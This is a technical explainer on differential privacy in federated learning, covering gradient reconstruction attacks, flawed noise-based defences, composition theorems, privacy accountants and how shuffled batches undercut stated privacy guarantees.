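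*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that seems to contradict all this. Under local differential privacy, each client adds noise before anything leaves its device. From one upload, computed on 16 ImageNet photographs at a stated ε of 10, the attack reconstructed most of the pictures well enough to show the main subject. The reconstructions had an average similarity score of 0.84, where 1 means identical. Five earlier attacks scored no better than random images.

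This experiment added very little noise. You et al. set the noise's standard deviation to 2cC/(mε), where m is the size of the client's dataset. With c = 1, C = 10, ε = 10 and m = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.002, which is a noise multiplier of 0.0002. At their ε of 10 and δ of 0.01, the exact formula for a single release requires a multiplier of about 0.35, which is about 1,750 times as large.

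Most of the gap comes from dividing by m. If a client clipped 1,000 gradients individually and then averaged them, replacing one example could move the average by at most 2C/1,000. The client in the experiment averages only 16 gradients and clips only the average, so replacing one example can move the result by up to 2C. The formula therefore doesn't apply to what the client sends, so the stated ε doesn't describe the client's protection.

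At a noise multiplier of 0.0002, ρ is 12.5 million. The theorem limits recovery only when ρ is below ln(1/κ). A photograph in the experiment has 150,528 colour values. Even if each could take any of 256 levels and the attacker knew nothing about them, ln(1/κ) would be only about 835,000. The theorem doesn't rule out complete recovery at this noise level, so the attack doesn't contradict it.

The attacking server also has considerable power, because it designs the model and the client runs it without inspection. The server inserts a layer that sends each photograph's gradient to a different neuron. An image-segmentation model blanks out the backgrounds, which leaves more of the clipped gradient for the subjects. Extra inputs fixed at zero return only noise, so the server can use them to measure the noise level. The bias gradient appears 500 times, so averaging the copies reduces its noise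 about 22-fold.

These changes matter because even this little noise adds up. Across the roughly 154 million weights that connect the colour values to the inserted layer's 1,024 neurons, the noise has a total length of about 25, while the whole clipped gradient has a length of at most 10. The noise in a single neuron's weights has a length of only about 0.8, and each of the 16 photographs would contribute a length of up to 2.5 if they shared the clipped gradient equally. The server has arranged for the signal to arrive in a few known places, so it avoids most of the noise without having a candidate to test.

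In other tests, neither clipping alone nor noise alone hindered the attack much. Smaller values of ε and larger batches made the attack's pictures worse. You et al. took their noise formula from earlier systems and argue that stronger noise would make the models unusable. If so, the designers of those systems had to choose between accuracy and protection, and readers could not tell which they had chosen from the ε of 10 in the documentation. To check what a stated ε means, a client needs to know the noise multiplier and exactly what the system clips.

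### Noise without a guarantee

Many other defences alter the gradient in ways that defeat known attacks but give no valid privacy guarantee. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes a recent example, Near Orthogonal Gradient Projection (NODE). Ren and Zhang observe that gradients shrink during training while the noise in DP-SGD stays the same size, so the noise dominates late in training. NODE adds noise in proportion to the gradient's length and only at right angles to it, so the noise does not push the model forwards or backwards along the gradient's direction. A setting α fixes the cosine of the angle between the original and altered gradients. At α = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient.

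The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 against CI-Net, an attack that uses a generative network. The model was an 18-layer ResNet with smooth activations, which make attacks easier. OUTPOST is another defence without a formal guarantee.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Similarity of reconstructions (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.94 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.29 |
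| OUTPOST | 61.7% | 0.94 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.24 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.08 |

Ren and Zhang also state a theorem that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with a suitable noise level. The theorem is false, and Anna's gradient is a counterexample. Take the noise vector (140, −60, 50, −30), which is at right angles to her gradient and about ten times as long. The server receives (134, −75, 47, −33), and dividing by the last number gives (−4.1, 2.3, −1.4), which is useless. But if the server suspects that the record is Anna's, it can compute her gradient, (−6, −15, −3, −3), multiply it number by number with what it received, and add the products. The total is 279, exactly the squared length of her gradient, because noise at right angles to the gradient adds nothing to the total.

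When the noise is continuous, a wrong record has zero probability of passing this test. The server can therefore confirm the right candidate every time, whereas Gaussian noise at σ = 1 would limit it to being right 69% of the time. The server could also find the record without a candidate in mind, by testing every possible record. Ten possible numbers of admissions, twenty of medicines, sixty lengths of stay and a yes or no for smoking give only 24,000 combinations. In a larger batch, the attacker would have to know the other examples, but differential privacy already assumes this knowledge.

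The proof is wrong because it considers only the overall size of the noise. Differential privacy requires noise in every direction in which a person's data could move the result, but NODE adds none in the most important direction and little in the others. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million parameters, so noise ten times as long as the gradient is only about 0.003 of the gradient's length in any one direction. The noise also reveals the gradient's length, because the message is always 1/α times as long as the gradient.

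The experiments show that NODE disrupts five existing attacks with a small loss of accuracy. But all five are older than NODE, and none uses the equation that exposed Anna. A new attack could add that equation to its search. The comparison with DP-SGD also gives little evidence of how much accuracy is lost under a real privacy guarantee, because it used noise multipliers of 0.001 and 0.004, at which a membership test would almost never fail. Small differences between the similarity scores may not be meaningful either. More noise should lower the similarity, but when the DP-SGD noise rose from 0.001 to 0.004, the score for the original *Deep Leakage* attack rose from 0.10 to 0.13.

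The protection such a defence gives can depend heavily on the attack, as tests of OUTPOST show. Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, designed OUTPOST on the view that gradient attacks are weak in real systems and that light protection is enough. It adds noise according to how widely the weights in each layer are spread and how informative the gradients are, and adds it less often as local training proceeds. In their tests it protected well against attacks like *Deep Leakage*. Ren and Zhang found that it cut the *Deep Leakage* attack's similarity score from 0.38 to 0.02, but that CI-Net still produced nearly perfect copies. They were testing a rival method, though, and the low accuracy in the table may mean that their settings didn't suit OUTPOST.

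Defences can also help an attacker. Yue and colleagues studied a client that sends manipulated updates to learn about other clients' data, and found that defences used in the wrong setting improved the quality of its reconstructions by 10 to 15% compared with no defence.

Another approach is to show that the gradient doesn't contain enough information to identify the data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, different batches can produce the same update. This happens, for instance, when a batch contains more input values than the model has parameters. For a model with 11 million parameters, about 75 ImageNet photographs would be enough. An attacker then cannot be certain of every pixel. But the batches that share an update may be almost identical, and Zhang and colleagues say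 that their result doesn't exclude an accurate approximate reconstruction, which can be enough to identify a person from a photograph of their face.

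## Why does the privacy loss grow when gradients are shared repeatedly?

Noise hides a gradient only if the attacker can't average it away. Anna's clipped gradient was (−0.36, −0.90, −0.18, −0.18). Suppose her hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each number, so that C = 1 and σ = 10. One such message is useless for recovering her record. But if the hospital sends the same gradient T times, with fresh noise each time, the server can average the messages. The gradient survives the averaging, while the independent draws of noise partly cancel, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of

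σC/√T

The remaining noise is 1 after 100 messages, 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million. At that point, dividing the first three numbers by the fourth gives values close to (2, 5, 1), and rounding them usually recovers Anna's record exactly.

In real training the model and its gradient change every round, so the server can't simply average the messages. This gives Anna only limited protection, because an attacker who wants to know whether she took part can still test each message against the gradient her record would have produced in that round, and combine the results. The privacy loss measures how much the attacker gains by doing this.

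### Privacy losses add

Let o₁ to o_T be the T messages. If their noise is independent and the hospital fixes all the computations in advance, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the separate probabilities, both with Anna's data and without it. The privacy loss is the logarithm of their ratio, so it splits into a sum:

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, derives the main rules of composition from this identity. For Gaussian noise the sum is easy to work out. If Anna's gradient has the full length C, each release has a loss of 1/(2σ²) + z/σ, where z is a standard normal number. Adding T of these adds their means and their variances, so

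L = T/(2σ²) + (√T/σ)·z

A single release with noise multiplier σ/√T has the same distribution of privacy losses as T releases with noise multiplier σ. An attacker who holds 100 releases at σ = 10 can therefore learn as much as one who holds a single release at σ = 1.

This holds even if the gradients point in different directions. We can write the T noisy sums one after another as a single list of numbers. Anna's contribution to that list has length √(C² + … + C²) = C√T, while the noise on each number still has standard deviation σC. Sharing T gradients is therefore the same as sharing one contribution that is √T times as long as the clipping limit C.

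The calculation assumes that Anna takes part in every round and that the attacker sees every release. Choosing participants at random reduces the privacy loss from each round, and in some cases the total loss levels off if the intermediate models stay hidden.

### When each gradient depends on earlier ones

The server uses the messages from round 1 to compute the model for round 2, and the round 2 gradients depend on that model, so the computations in training are not fixed in advance. *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning* (Girgis, Data and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats private gradient descent as "a sequence of many adaptive DP mechanisms", where "adaptive" means that each release may depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

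The losses still add. Before round 2 the attacker has seen o₁ and can compute the model w₂ from it. Once o₁ is known, w₂ is the same whether or not Anna's data went into o₁. Everyone else therefore computes the same gradients in both cases, and round 2 differs only in whether Anna's own clipped gradient goes into the sum. The probability of both messages is

P(o₁, o₂) = P(o₁) · P(o₂ | o₁)

Dividing the version with Anna by the version without her and taking the logarithm gives L₁ + L₂ again. The first output can change the direction of her next gradient, but clipping keeps the gradient's length at or below C. If the length is always C, L₂ has the same normal distribution whatever o₁ was, so the formula for the total stays exact. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

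Anna's gradient may also be shorter than C in some rounds, by an amount that depends on what happened before. The total is then no longer exactly normal, and zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) supplies an upper bound. A procedure satisfies it with parameter ρ if, for every a ≥ 0,

E[e^(aL)] ≤ e^(a(a+1)ρ)

A Gaussian release with a gradient of length C meets this bound with equality at ρ = 1/(2σ²). The exponential of a sum is a product, so Steinke can bound the rounds one at a time. Whatever the earlier outputs were, the next round multiplies the left side by at most e^(a(a+1)ρ). The values of ρ therefore add, even when σ differs between rounds. Dong and colleagues prove the same kind of result with membership tests. If each round's test is at least as hard as some reference test, whatever the earlier outputs were, then the combined test is at least as hard as the reference tests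 combined.

The bound also holds if the server cheats. *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, 2010) defines adaptive composition as a game. In each round, an adversary picks a private procedure and two databases, one with Bob's data and one with junk in its place. The adversary sees the procedure's output on one of the databases and uses it to plan the next round. The outputs come either all from the databases with Bob's data or all from the ones with junk, and the adversary tries to find out which. The privacy guarantee has to hold for every strategy. So even if a malicious server designs each model to extract as much as possible about Anna, ρ can't exceed T/(2σ²), provided that her hospital clips and adds the noise correctly.

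The game lets the adversary switch between databases, so it also covers a person whose data several organisations hold. If Anna's hospital, her bank and her phone's keyboard each train a private model, her privacy losses from all three add up, even if the three never communicate.

In each round, the model must depend on Anna's data only through messages that already contain noise. A hospital could break this condition by accident if it kept a private, noise-free copy of the model and continued training from that copy. The other patients' gradients would then also depend on whether Anna had taken part, so clipping her own gradient would no longer limit her influence to C.

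### From one release to 10,000

To state the total as an ε, start with the chance that the loss exceeds ε. The zCDP condition limits this chance to e^(a(a+1)ρ − aε) for any positive a. Choosing a = (ε − ρ)/(2ρ) makes the limit as small as possible, namely exp(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), where ρ = T/(2σ²)

The table shows the formula's results for σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The exact ε comes from the formula for a single Gaussian release with multiplier σ/√T. The last column, Φ(√T/(2σ)), is the success rate of the best possible guess about whether Anna took part.

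| Releases T | ρ | ε from the formula | Exact ε | Best guess about membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 18 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 98 | 92 | almost 100% |

After 10,000 releases, the attacker guesses wrong about once in 3.5 million attempts, even though each message has as much noise as in the first row, where the attacker could do little better than chance.

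The growth rate also changes with the number of releases, T. The formula's ε rises 11-fold between 1 and 100 releases, close to the 10-fold rise that √T growth would give, but 18-fold between 100 and 10,000. A single release has a mean loss of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it points the attacker in the wrong direction 48% of the time. Over a few releases, right and wrong hints mostly cancel, and the total loss is mostly random variation, which grows like √T. But the hints are right slightly more often than wrong, so the mean loss grows like T and eventually outweighs the variation. After 10,000 releases the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is only 10, so the total almost never points the attacker in the wrong direction.

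The two terms of the formula are equal at T = 8σ² ln(1/δ), which is about 9,200 releases in the example. As T increases further, the growth of ε approaches linear. But ε is already above 90 when the terms are equal, which makes the guarantee useless, so the √T rate is the one that matters in practice.

A fixed guarantee also needs more noise as the number of releases grows. To keep the exact ε at 1, with δ still 10⁻⁵, σ has to be about 3.7 for one release, 37 for 100 and 118 for 1,000. The ten hospitals that train together for 1,000 rounds would therefore need about 32 times as much noise per round as a project that uses each person's data once.

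### Adding up ε instead

Many composition theorems use only the ε and δ of each release, ε₀ and δ₀, and ignore the kind of noise behind them. Basic composition adds these values, so T releases together satisfy (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-differential privacy. When δ₀ is 0, this holds because each release changes the probability ratio by a factor of at most e^ε₀, so T releases change it by a factor of at most e^(Tε₀). At σ = 10, the formula gave each release an ε₀ of 0.485, so basic composition gives 100 releases a total ε of 48.5.

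Smith (2025) points out in *Advanced Composition* that Tε₀ is the best provable bound if δ must stay at 0. Steinke's blog post *Composition Basics* (2022) gives an example that reaches this bound. Suppose someone publishes 100 counts with Laplace noise, and Anna's data adds 1 to each. If all 100 noise draws are positive, every count has the maximum loss and the total is exactly 100ε₀. But the chance of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰, so allowing even a tiny δ lets us ignore this case.

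The advanced composition theorem of Dwork and colleagues makes use of that. For any δ′ above 0, T releases together satisfy (ε′, Tδ₀ + δ′)-differential privacy, adaptively chosen or not, with

ε′ = ε₀√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)

To see where the terms come from, take δ₀ = 0, so that each loss lies between −ε₀ and ε₀. The loss can't be ε₀ for every output, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 both with and without Anna's data. If some outputs are more likely with her data, others must be less likely. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average loss is therefore at most ε₀(e^ε₀ − 1), which is close to ε₀² when ε₀ is small. The second term is T times this bound.

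The first term allows for the total privacy loss rising above its expected path by chance. Each round can move the total only a limited amount from that path, so Azuma's inequality applies, even when each round depends on earlier ones. It shows that the total rises more than ε₀√(2T ln(1/δ′)) above the path with probability at most δ′. If δ₀ is positive, each release still behaves like one with a strict limit of ε₀, except with probability δ₀, and these probabilities add up to Tδ₀ over T rounds.

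For the example's 100 releases, with δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem gives an ε of about 54, which is worse than the 48.5 from basic composition. At this ε₀, the theorem gives a smaller ε than basic composition only from 163 releases onwards. If ε₀ is above ln 2, or about 0.69, it never does, because the second term alone is larger than Tε₀. The theorem helps most when there are many releases that each reveal very little. For 10,000 releases at ε₀ = 0.01, basic composition gives 100 and advanced composition gives 5.8.

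The guarantee in the example is weak partly because it overestimates the average loss. Steinke proves that the average is at most ε₀²/2, and using this bound in the second term reduces the total from 54 to 35.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, settled how far such improvements can go. They describe an attacker by two error rates: how often the attacker concludes that Anna took part when she didn't, and how often the attacker misses her when she did. An (ε, δ) guarantee is equivalent to a limit on how small both rates can be at once. They then compare procedures using a theorem from 1953. If procedure A allows an attacker every combination of error rates that procedure B allows, someone with only A's output can process it to imitate B's output.

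The most revealing procedure that ε₀ and δ₀ permit resembles the coin-flip survey about drug use. With probability δ₀, it reveals for certain whether Anna took part. Otherwise, it gives the correct answer with probability e^ε₀/(1 + e^ε₀) and the wrong answer the rest of the time. Any other procedure with the same ε₀ and δ₀ can be reproduced by processing this one's output, so T releases of any kind can't reveal more than T of these coin-flip reports.

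That turns the worst case into a matter of counting lies. If i of the T reports are lies, the total loss is (T − 2i)ε₀. For each whole number i up to T/2, the releases together satisfy differential privacy with

ε = (T − 2i)ε₀ and δ = 1 − (1 − δ₀)^T · (1 − δᵢ)

δᵢ = Σ C(T, l) · (e^((T−l)ε₀) − e^((T−2i+l)ε₀)) / (1 + e^ε₀)^T

The sum runs over l from 0 to i − 1, and C(T, l) is the number of ways to choose l reports out of T. In the example, i = 19 keeps δᵢ just below 10⁻⁵ and gives ε = 62 × 0.485, or about 30. No theorem that uses only ε₀ and δ₀ can give a substantially tighter bound.

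| Method, for 100 releases at σ = 10 | Total ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced composition (2010) | 54 | 0.00101 |
| Basic composition | 48.5 | 0.00100 |
| Advanced composition with the smaller average | 35 | 0.00101 |
| Optimal composition of ε₀ and δ₀ | 30 | 0.00101 |
| Adding ρ, then converting | 5.3 | 0.00001 |
| Exact Gaussian calculation | 4.4 | 0.00001 |

The "optimal" 30 is nearly seven times the true value, and its δ is a hundred times larger as well. This is because a Gaussian release at σ = 10 rarely has a loss as large as ε₀ = 0.485. Its loss is typically around 0.1 in either direction, while the coin-flip procedure's is 0.485 in either direction almost every time. The average loss is about 0.115 for the coin-flip procedure and 0.005 for the Gaussian release. Reducing each release to ε₀ and δ₀ before adding discards this difference, so it is better to add ρ, or the whole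 distribution of losses, and convert to ε only at the end.

*Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes an extension of the optimal composition theorem to releases that also satisfy a limit on total variation, which measures how far the accuracy of the best membership guess can rise above 50%. This limit gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss whenever it is a meaningful restriction. It would be at σ = 10, where the best guess from one release is right only 52% of the time.

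### Could a cleverer method avoid the growth?

For Gaussian noise, the distribution of the total privacy loss is known exactly, so a better proof cannot make the loss smaller. Another kind of noise, or a rule about which questions to answer, might still avoid the problem. For instance, the hospital could defeat simple averaging by storing its first noisy answer to each question and repeating it whenever somebody asks again.

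But an attacker can also combine answers to different questions. Steinke gives the example of an employer who pays for health insurance and sees how many employees are currently having cancer treatment. The employer cannot tell from a single count who is being treated, but if the count rises by one on the day somebody new joins, the employer can infer that the new employee is probably having treatment.

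*Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows that an attacker can combine many inexact answers to reconstruct nearly all of a database. The database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker names groups of people and asks how many in each group have it. Each answer may be wrong by up to E. If the attacker can ask about every possible group, they only need to find a database that fits all the answers to within E, because any such database must be nearly correct.

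Suppose the attacker's database lists some people as healthy who actually have the disease. The true count of ill people in this group is the size of the group, and the count in the attacker's database is 0. Both counts are within E of the published answer for the group, so it has at most 2E members. By the same argument, the database lists at most 2E healthy people as ill. The attacker is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and answers that are never off by more than 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

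The attack works whether the errors come from Gaussian noise, rounding, stored answers, deliberate lies or anything else. However, it needs 2ⁿ questions, which is infeasible for a database of 1,000 people. Dinur and Nissim also proved a more practical version, in which a moderate number of questions (polynomial in n) is enough if the errors are well below √n. For a database of a million people, √n is 1,000, so an attacker could eventually rebuild almost all of it from counts that were reliably accurate to within a few dozen.

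These results concern counts, but training involves similar queries. A single neuron's gradient is a weighted sum of the patients' records, with weights that depend on the current model, so sharing a gradient for each new model amounts to answering a new query about the same patients.

Steinke gives a lower bound for differential privacy itself. Suppose someone publishes k averages, each the share of n people who have some yes-or-no characteristic. If δ is at most 1/(100n) and k is at least 200(e^ε − 1)²n, then for some datasets the typical (root-mean-square) error of these averages is at least

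√k / (16n(e^ε − 1)), or 0.1 if that is smaller

For 1,000 people, ε = 1 and a million questions, this gives an error of at least 36 people per count. The constant is far from tight, since Gaussian noise with the same guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵ would need a standard deviation of about 3,700. But the bound holds for every private method, and it grows like √k, as the Gaussian noise does. The proof uses a membership test, in which an attacker measures how strongly the answers correlate with one person's data. Accurate answers to that many questions must correlate with the data of the people included.

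Using Gaussian noise doesn't cause the growth either. Kairouz and colleagues show that, for queries that return a single number, Laplace noise can give the same guarantee after T releases as Gaussian noise of the same variance.

### Rounds that cost nothing

A round that doesn't use Anna's data adds nothing to her privacy loss because, given the earlier outputs, the new message has the same distribution whether or not her data was ever in the system. Any traces of her data in the current model come from earlier releases that the total already includes. Kairouz and colleagues make the same point about counts, where only questions whose answers would change with the person's data add to the total. A phone that takes part in 3 of 5,000 rounds has the privacy loss of 3 releases.

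A hospital can divide its patients into ten groups and use a different group in each of ten rounds, so that each patient's data contributes to only one shared gradient. However, each gradient is then computed from a tenth of the patients, so the same amount of noise distorts it more.

Sending the same noisy message twice also adds no privacy loss. If a phone loses its connection halfway through an upload, it can resend the stored copy. If it instead adds fresh noise to the same gradient, the server may receive two versions that it can average to reduce the noise, and both releases count toward the privacy loss.

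Anna still loses a little privacy in rounds where her gradient is short. A gradient of length ‖v‖ adds ‖v‖²/(2σ²C²) to ρ, so one at a tenth of the maximum length adds a hundredth of the maximum amount. As the model learns to predict her stay correctly, her actual privacy loss per round may therefore fall well below the official figure. The hospital can't safely publish that lower figure, because the length of her gradient depends on her record.

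If the hospital deletes Anna's data at her request after round 50, later rounds add nothing to her privacy loss, as long as the hospital keeps no private copy of a model trained on her data. The loss from the first 50 rounds remains, because anyone who received the hospital's messages in those rounds can keep them.

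## How is the accumulated loss counted in real training?

A privacy accountant is a program that adds up the privacy loss of a whole training run. Engineers give it the noise multiplier σ, the number of releases T, a value of δ and the sampling rate q, the probability that a given record takes part in a given round. It returns an ε. The Gaussian composition formula gives the exact total when Anna's record enters every round. In most training, her record enters only some rounds, chosen at random, which makes the loss much smaller but harder to calculate.

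### Why random participation helps

Suppose Anna's hospital uses Poisson sampling: in every round, it includes each patient's record in the sum with probability q = 0.01, independently of other patients and earlier rounds. With σ = 1 and T = 10,000, Anna's record is included about 100 times, and the attacker doesn't know in which rounds.

Give the attacker everyone else's contribution, as before. What remains of the message, measured along Anna's gradient in units of C, is a number x with standard deviation σ. Without her record, x is centred on 0. With it, x is centred on 1 with probability q and on 0 the rest of the time. The privacy loss of the round is therefore

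L = ln(1 − q + q·e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)))

At x = 1, this loss is 0.0065, but it would be 0.5 if the attacker knew that Anna was in the round. *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version of the rule, called amplification by sampling. If a round is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private for those who take part, sampling improves the guarantee to ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) and δ = qδ₀. For small ε₀, the new ε is roughly qε₀.

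When q is small, L is close to q times (e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)) − 1), and without Anna's record the variance of the bracket is e^(1/σ²) − 1. The sum of 10,000 such small terms is nearly normal. The whole run then resembles one Gaussian release, in which the attacker has to tell apart two normal distributions whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart:

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = 0.01 × 100 × √1.718 = 1.31

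The table compares this with what the attacker could learn under other conditions, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Anna's participation | μ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 rounds | 100 | about 5,400 |
| 100 rounds, and the attacker knows which | 10 | 92 |
| A 1% chance in each round, and the attacker doesn't know when | 1.31 | about 6 |

Most of the protection in the last row is worth having only because the other rows are so bad, but a sum over 1% of the patients carries about a hundredth of the signal, so the same noise distorts it a hundred times as much. If every patient took part in every round with σ = 100, the ratio of noise to signal would be the same and μ would be √10,000/100 = 1, which is slightly better than 1.31. *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves that over many rounds, for a fixed guarantee, sampling at rate q behaves like full participation with noise σ/q. Sampling mainly saves the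 hospital computation, since it has to work out only 1% of the gradients each round.

### Four counts of the same run

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant in 2016, together with DP-SGD. It follows averages of exponentials of the privacy loss. For each order α above 1, it computes

R(α) = ln E[e^((α−1)L)] / (α − 1)

with Anna's record present. Mironov later developed the same quantity into Rényi differential privacy. The values of R(α) add across rounds, and for any α the whole run satisfies

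ε = T·R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The accountant tries many orders and keeps the smallest result. In the example, α = 4 is the best whole number. The average E[e^(3L)] is 1.00109, so T·R(4) is 3.63. The second term is 11.51/3 = 3.84, and the total is about 7.5.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy uses the same averages but requires R(α) ≤ αρ with the same ρ at every order. With sampling, R(α) can grow much faster than α. In the example, it rises from about 0.0004 at α = 4 to about 5 at α = 20, so a ρ large enough to cover the high orders would lose nearly all the benefit of sampling at the low ones. The moments accountant avoids this by treating each order separately. Its bound is still loose because the final conversion to ε relies on a few averages, which don't fully determine how often the loss exceeds ε. A sharper conversion formula lowers the bound from 7.5 to 6.7.

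The Gaussian accountant keeps only μ. With μ = 1.31, the formula for a single Gaussian release gives an ε of 6.0. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) found in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* that this approximation can significantly underreport the true ε, making training look more private than it is. They also found that Rényi accounting significantly overestimates ε.

The error is largest when the noise is weak and participation rare. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, studied one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The central-limit formula gives a μ of 0.073, and hence an ε of about 0.28, while their numerical accountant gives an ε of 1.96. Nearly all of the risk in that setting comes from a single round in which Anna takes part and the noise points in the direction of her gradient. A normal curve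 fitted to the typical rounds misses that risk. The *Edgeworth Accountant* (2022) adds correction terms to the normal curve and gives upper and lower bounds that hold for a finite number of rounds.

Numerical accountants keep the whole distribution of L. Adding independent losses means convolving their distributions, which is fast with a fast Fourier transform once the possible losses are sorted into narrow bins, though the sorting introduces rounding errors. As *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) explains, pessimistic rounding gives a guaranteed upper bound, and optimistic rounding shows how much of the reported ε comes from rounding. Gopi and colleagues shift the bins so that rounding preserves the average loss. Errors from different rounds then partly cancel, so the total error grows like √T and much wider bins suffice. *Connect the Dots* (2022) notes that numerical accounting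 also covers procedures for which the averages in the moments accountant are infinite.

| Accountant | What it keeps | ε in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Moments accountant | Averages of e^((α−1)L) | 7.5 |
| Rényi, with the sharper conversion | The same averages | 6.7 |
| Gaussian (central limit) | μ | 6.0 |
| Exact value, which numerical accountants approach | The whole distribution of L | 6.2 |

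In this example the central-limit formula is off by only 0.2, because Anna takes part about 100 times and no single round dominates the total loss. The gap between 7.5 and 6.2 matters more in practice, because a hospital that had promised an ε of 7.5 could train for over a third more rounds if it counted the loss exactly.

*Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy* (Kim, Günlü and Schaefer, 2021) compares methods of counting privacy loss for 100 clients that each add their own noise. At ε = 0.3 after 70,000 rounds, the guaranteed gap between the model's error and the best achievable error under the sharper conversion is less than half the gap under the moments accountant and less than a hundredth of the gap under advanced composition. These are theoretical guarantees for convex problems, and real training may gain less. The required noise variance rises with the number of rounds,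 T, under every method compared, and under the paper's own bound it grows in proportion to T when δ is small.

### When the code shuffles

All four counts assume Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the data and splits it into batches of equal size, because computers handle fixed batches more efficiently and random access is slow when a dataset doesn't fit in memory. Chua and colleagues report that it had become common to train with shuffling but publish the ε for Poisson sampling, a practice that *How to DP-fy ML* calls "common, though inaccurate". According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale implementations still use shuffling.

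Shuffling can give a much larger ε than Poisson sampling. In the setting with σ = 0.5, Poisson sampling gives an ε of at most 1.96, but Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling gives at least 10.994. Processing the records in a fixed order that the attacker knows gives 10.997, so shuffling added almost no privacy. At σ = 1.3, ε was at most 0.031 for Poisson sampling and at least 0.26 for shuffling.

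The other patients' gradients can reveal which batch contains Anna. Take C = 1 and suppose that every other patient's clipped gradient is −1 while Anna's is +1. A batch of b other patients sums to −b, and the batch with Anna sums to −b + 2. At σ = 0.5, her batch's sum is four standard deviations of the noise above the others, about as far as the most extreme noise among 10,000 batches. The attacker can often identify her batch, and her protection is then close to what it would be if her batch were public. Poisson sampling prevents this because whether another patient takes part is independent of whether Anna does.

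Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the gap remains over several passes, even with reshuffling before each one. Their figures are lower bounds on the loss, and they call finding a useful upper bound for shuffling an open problem. A cautious hospital would therefore need to report the figure for a fixed order. The example's 10,000 rounds are 100 passes through the data, which in a fixed order count as one release with noise σ/√100. That puts ε at 92 instead of 6.2. The true figure for shuffling could be far below 92, since σ = 1 is less extreme than 0.5, but the hospital couldn't prove that with a fixed-order calculation.

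One fix is to sample the way the accounting assumes. Chua and colleagues draw Poisson batches, cap their size, and fill small batches with dummy records that have no effect. The cap increases δ slightly, so they set it high enough to make the increase negligible. On 46 million online advertising records, models trained this way did about as well as models trained on shuffled batches at the same σ. When both methods had to meet the same correctly counted ε, Poisson sampling did better at small values of ε and shuffling did slightly better at large ones.

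Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) describe another repair, called Balls-and-Bins, in *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD*. The software puts each record into one batch at random, independently of the others, so batch sizes vary and the other patients' places reveal nothing about Anna's. Balls-and-Bins is provably never less private than shuffling, and it is almost as easy to implement.

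But the accounting is harder. Anna is in exactly one batch per pass, so the batches are no longer independent, and the attacker has to average over every batch she could be in. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) explains that composition adds privacy losses, while this kind of sampling adds their exponentials. The paper studies faster ways to compute the sum of exponentials, because a realistic analysis can involve thousands of terms in each of more than ten thousand updates.

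No sampling scheme makes up for very weak noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, considered one shuffled pass in M batches and proved that an attacker has a substantial advantage unless

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

For 10,000 batches, the threshold is 0.23, and below it the best attacker correctly guesses whether a record was in the training data at least 73% of the time. With a million batches, the threshold falls only to 0.19. The same limit holds for Balls-and-Bins and, up to a constant factor, for Poisson sampling. This limit applies to an attacker who sees every noisy sum and knows all the other records, as in the standard definition of differential privacy.

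### When the attacker knows who took part

In federated learning, the hospital can randomly select patients, and the server can randomly select clients. The hospital can keep its selection secret. The server knows when it selected Anna's phone, so the phone gets no amplification against the server. If the phone adds noise with σ = 1 and takes part 100 times, its ε against the server is 92, as shown in the middle row of the first table. The figure of 6.2 can still hold against people who see only the resulting models, provided that the server keeps the list of participants secret.

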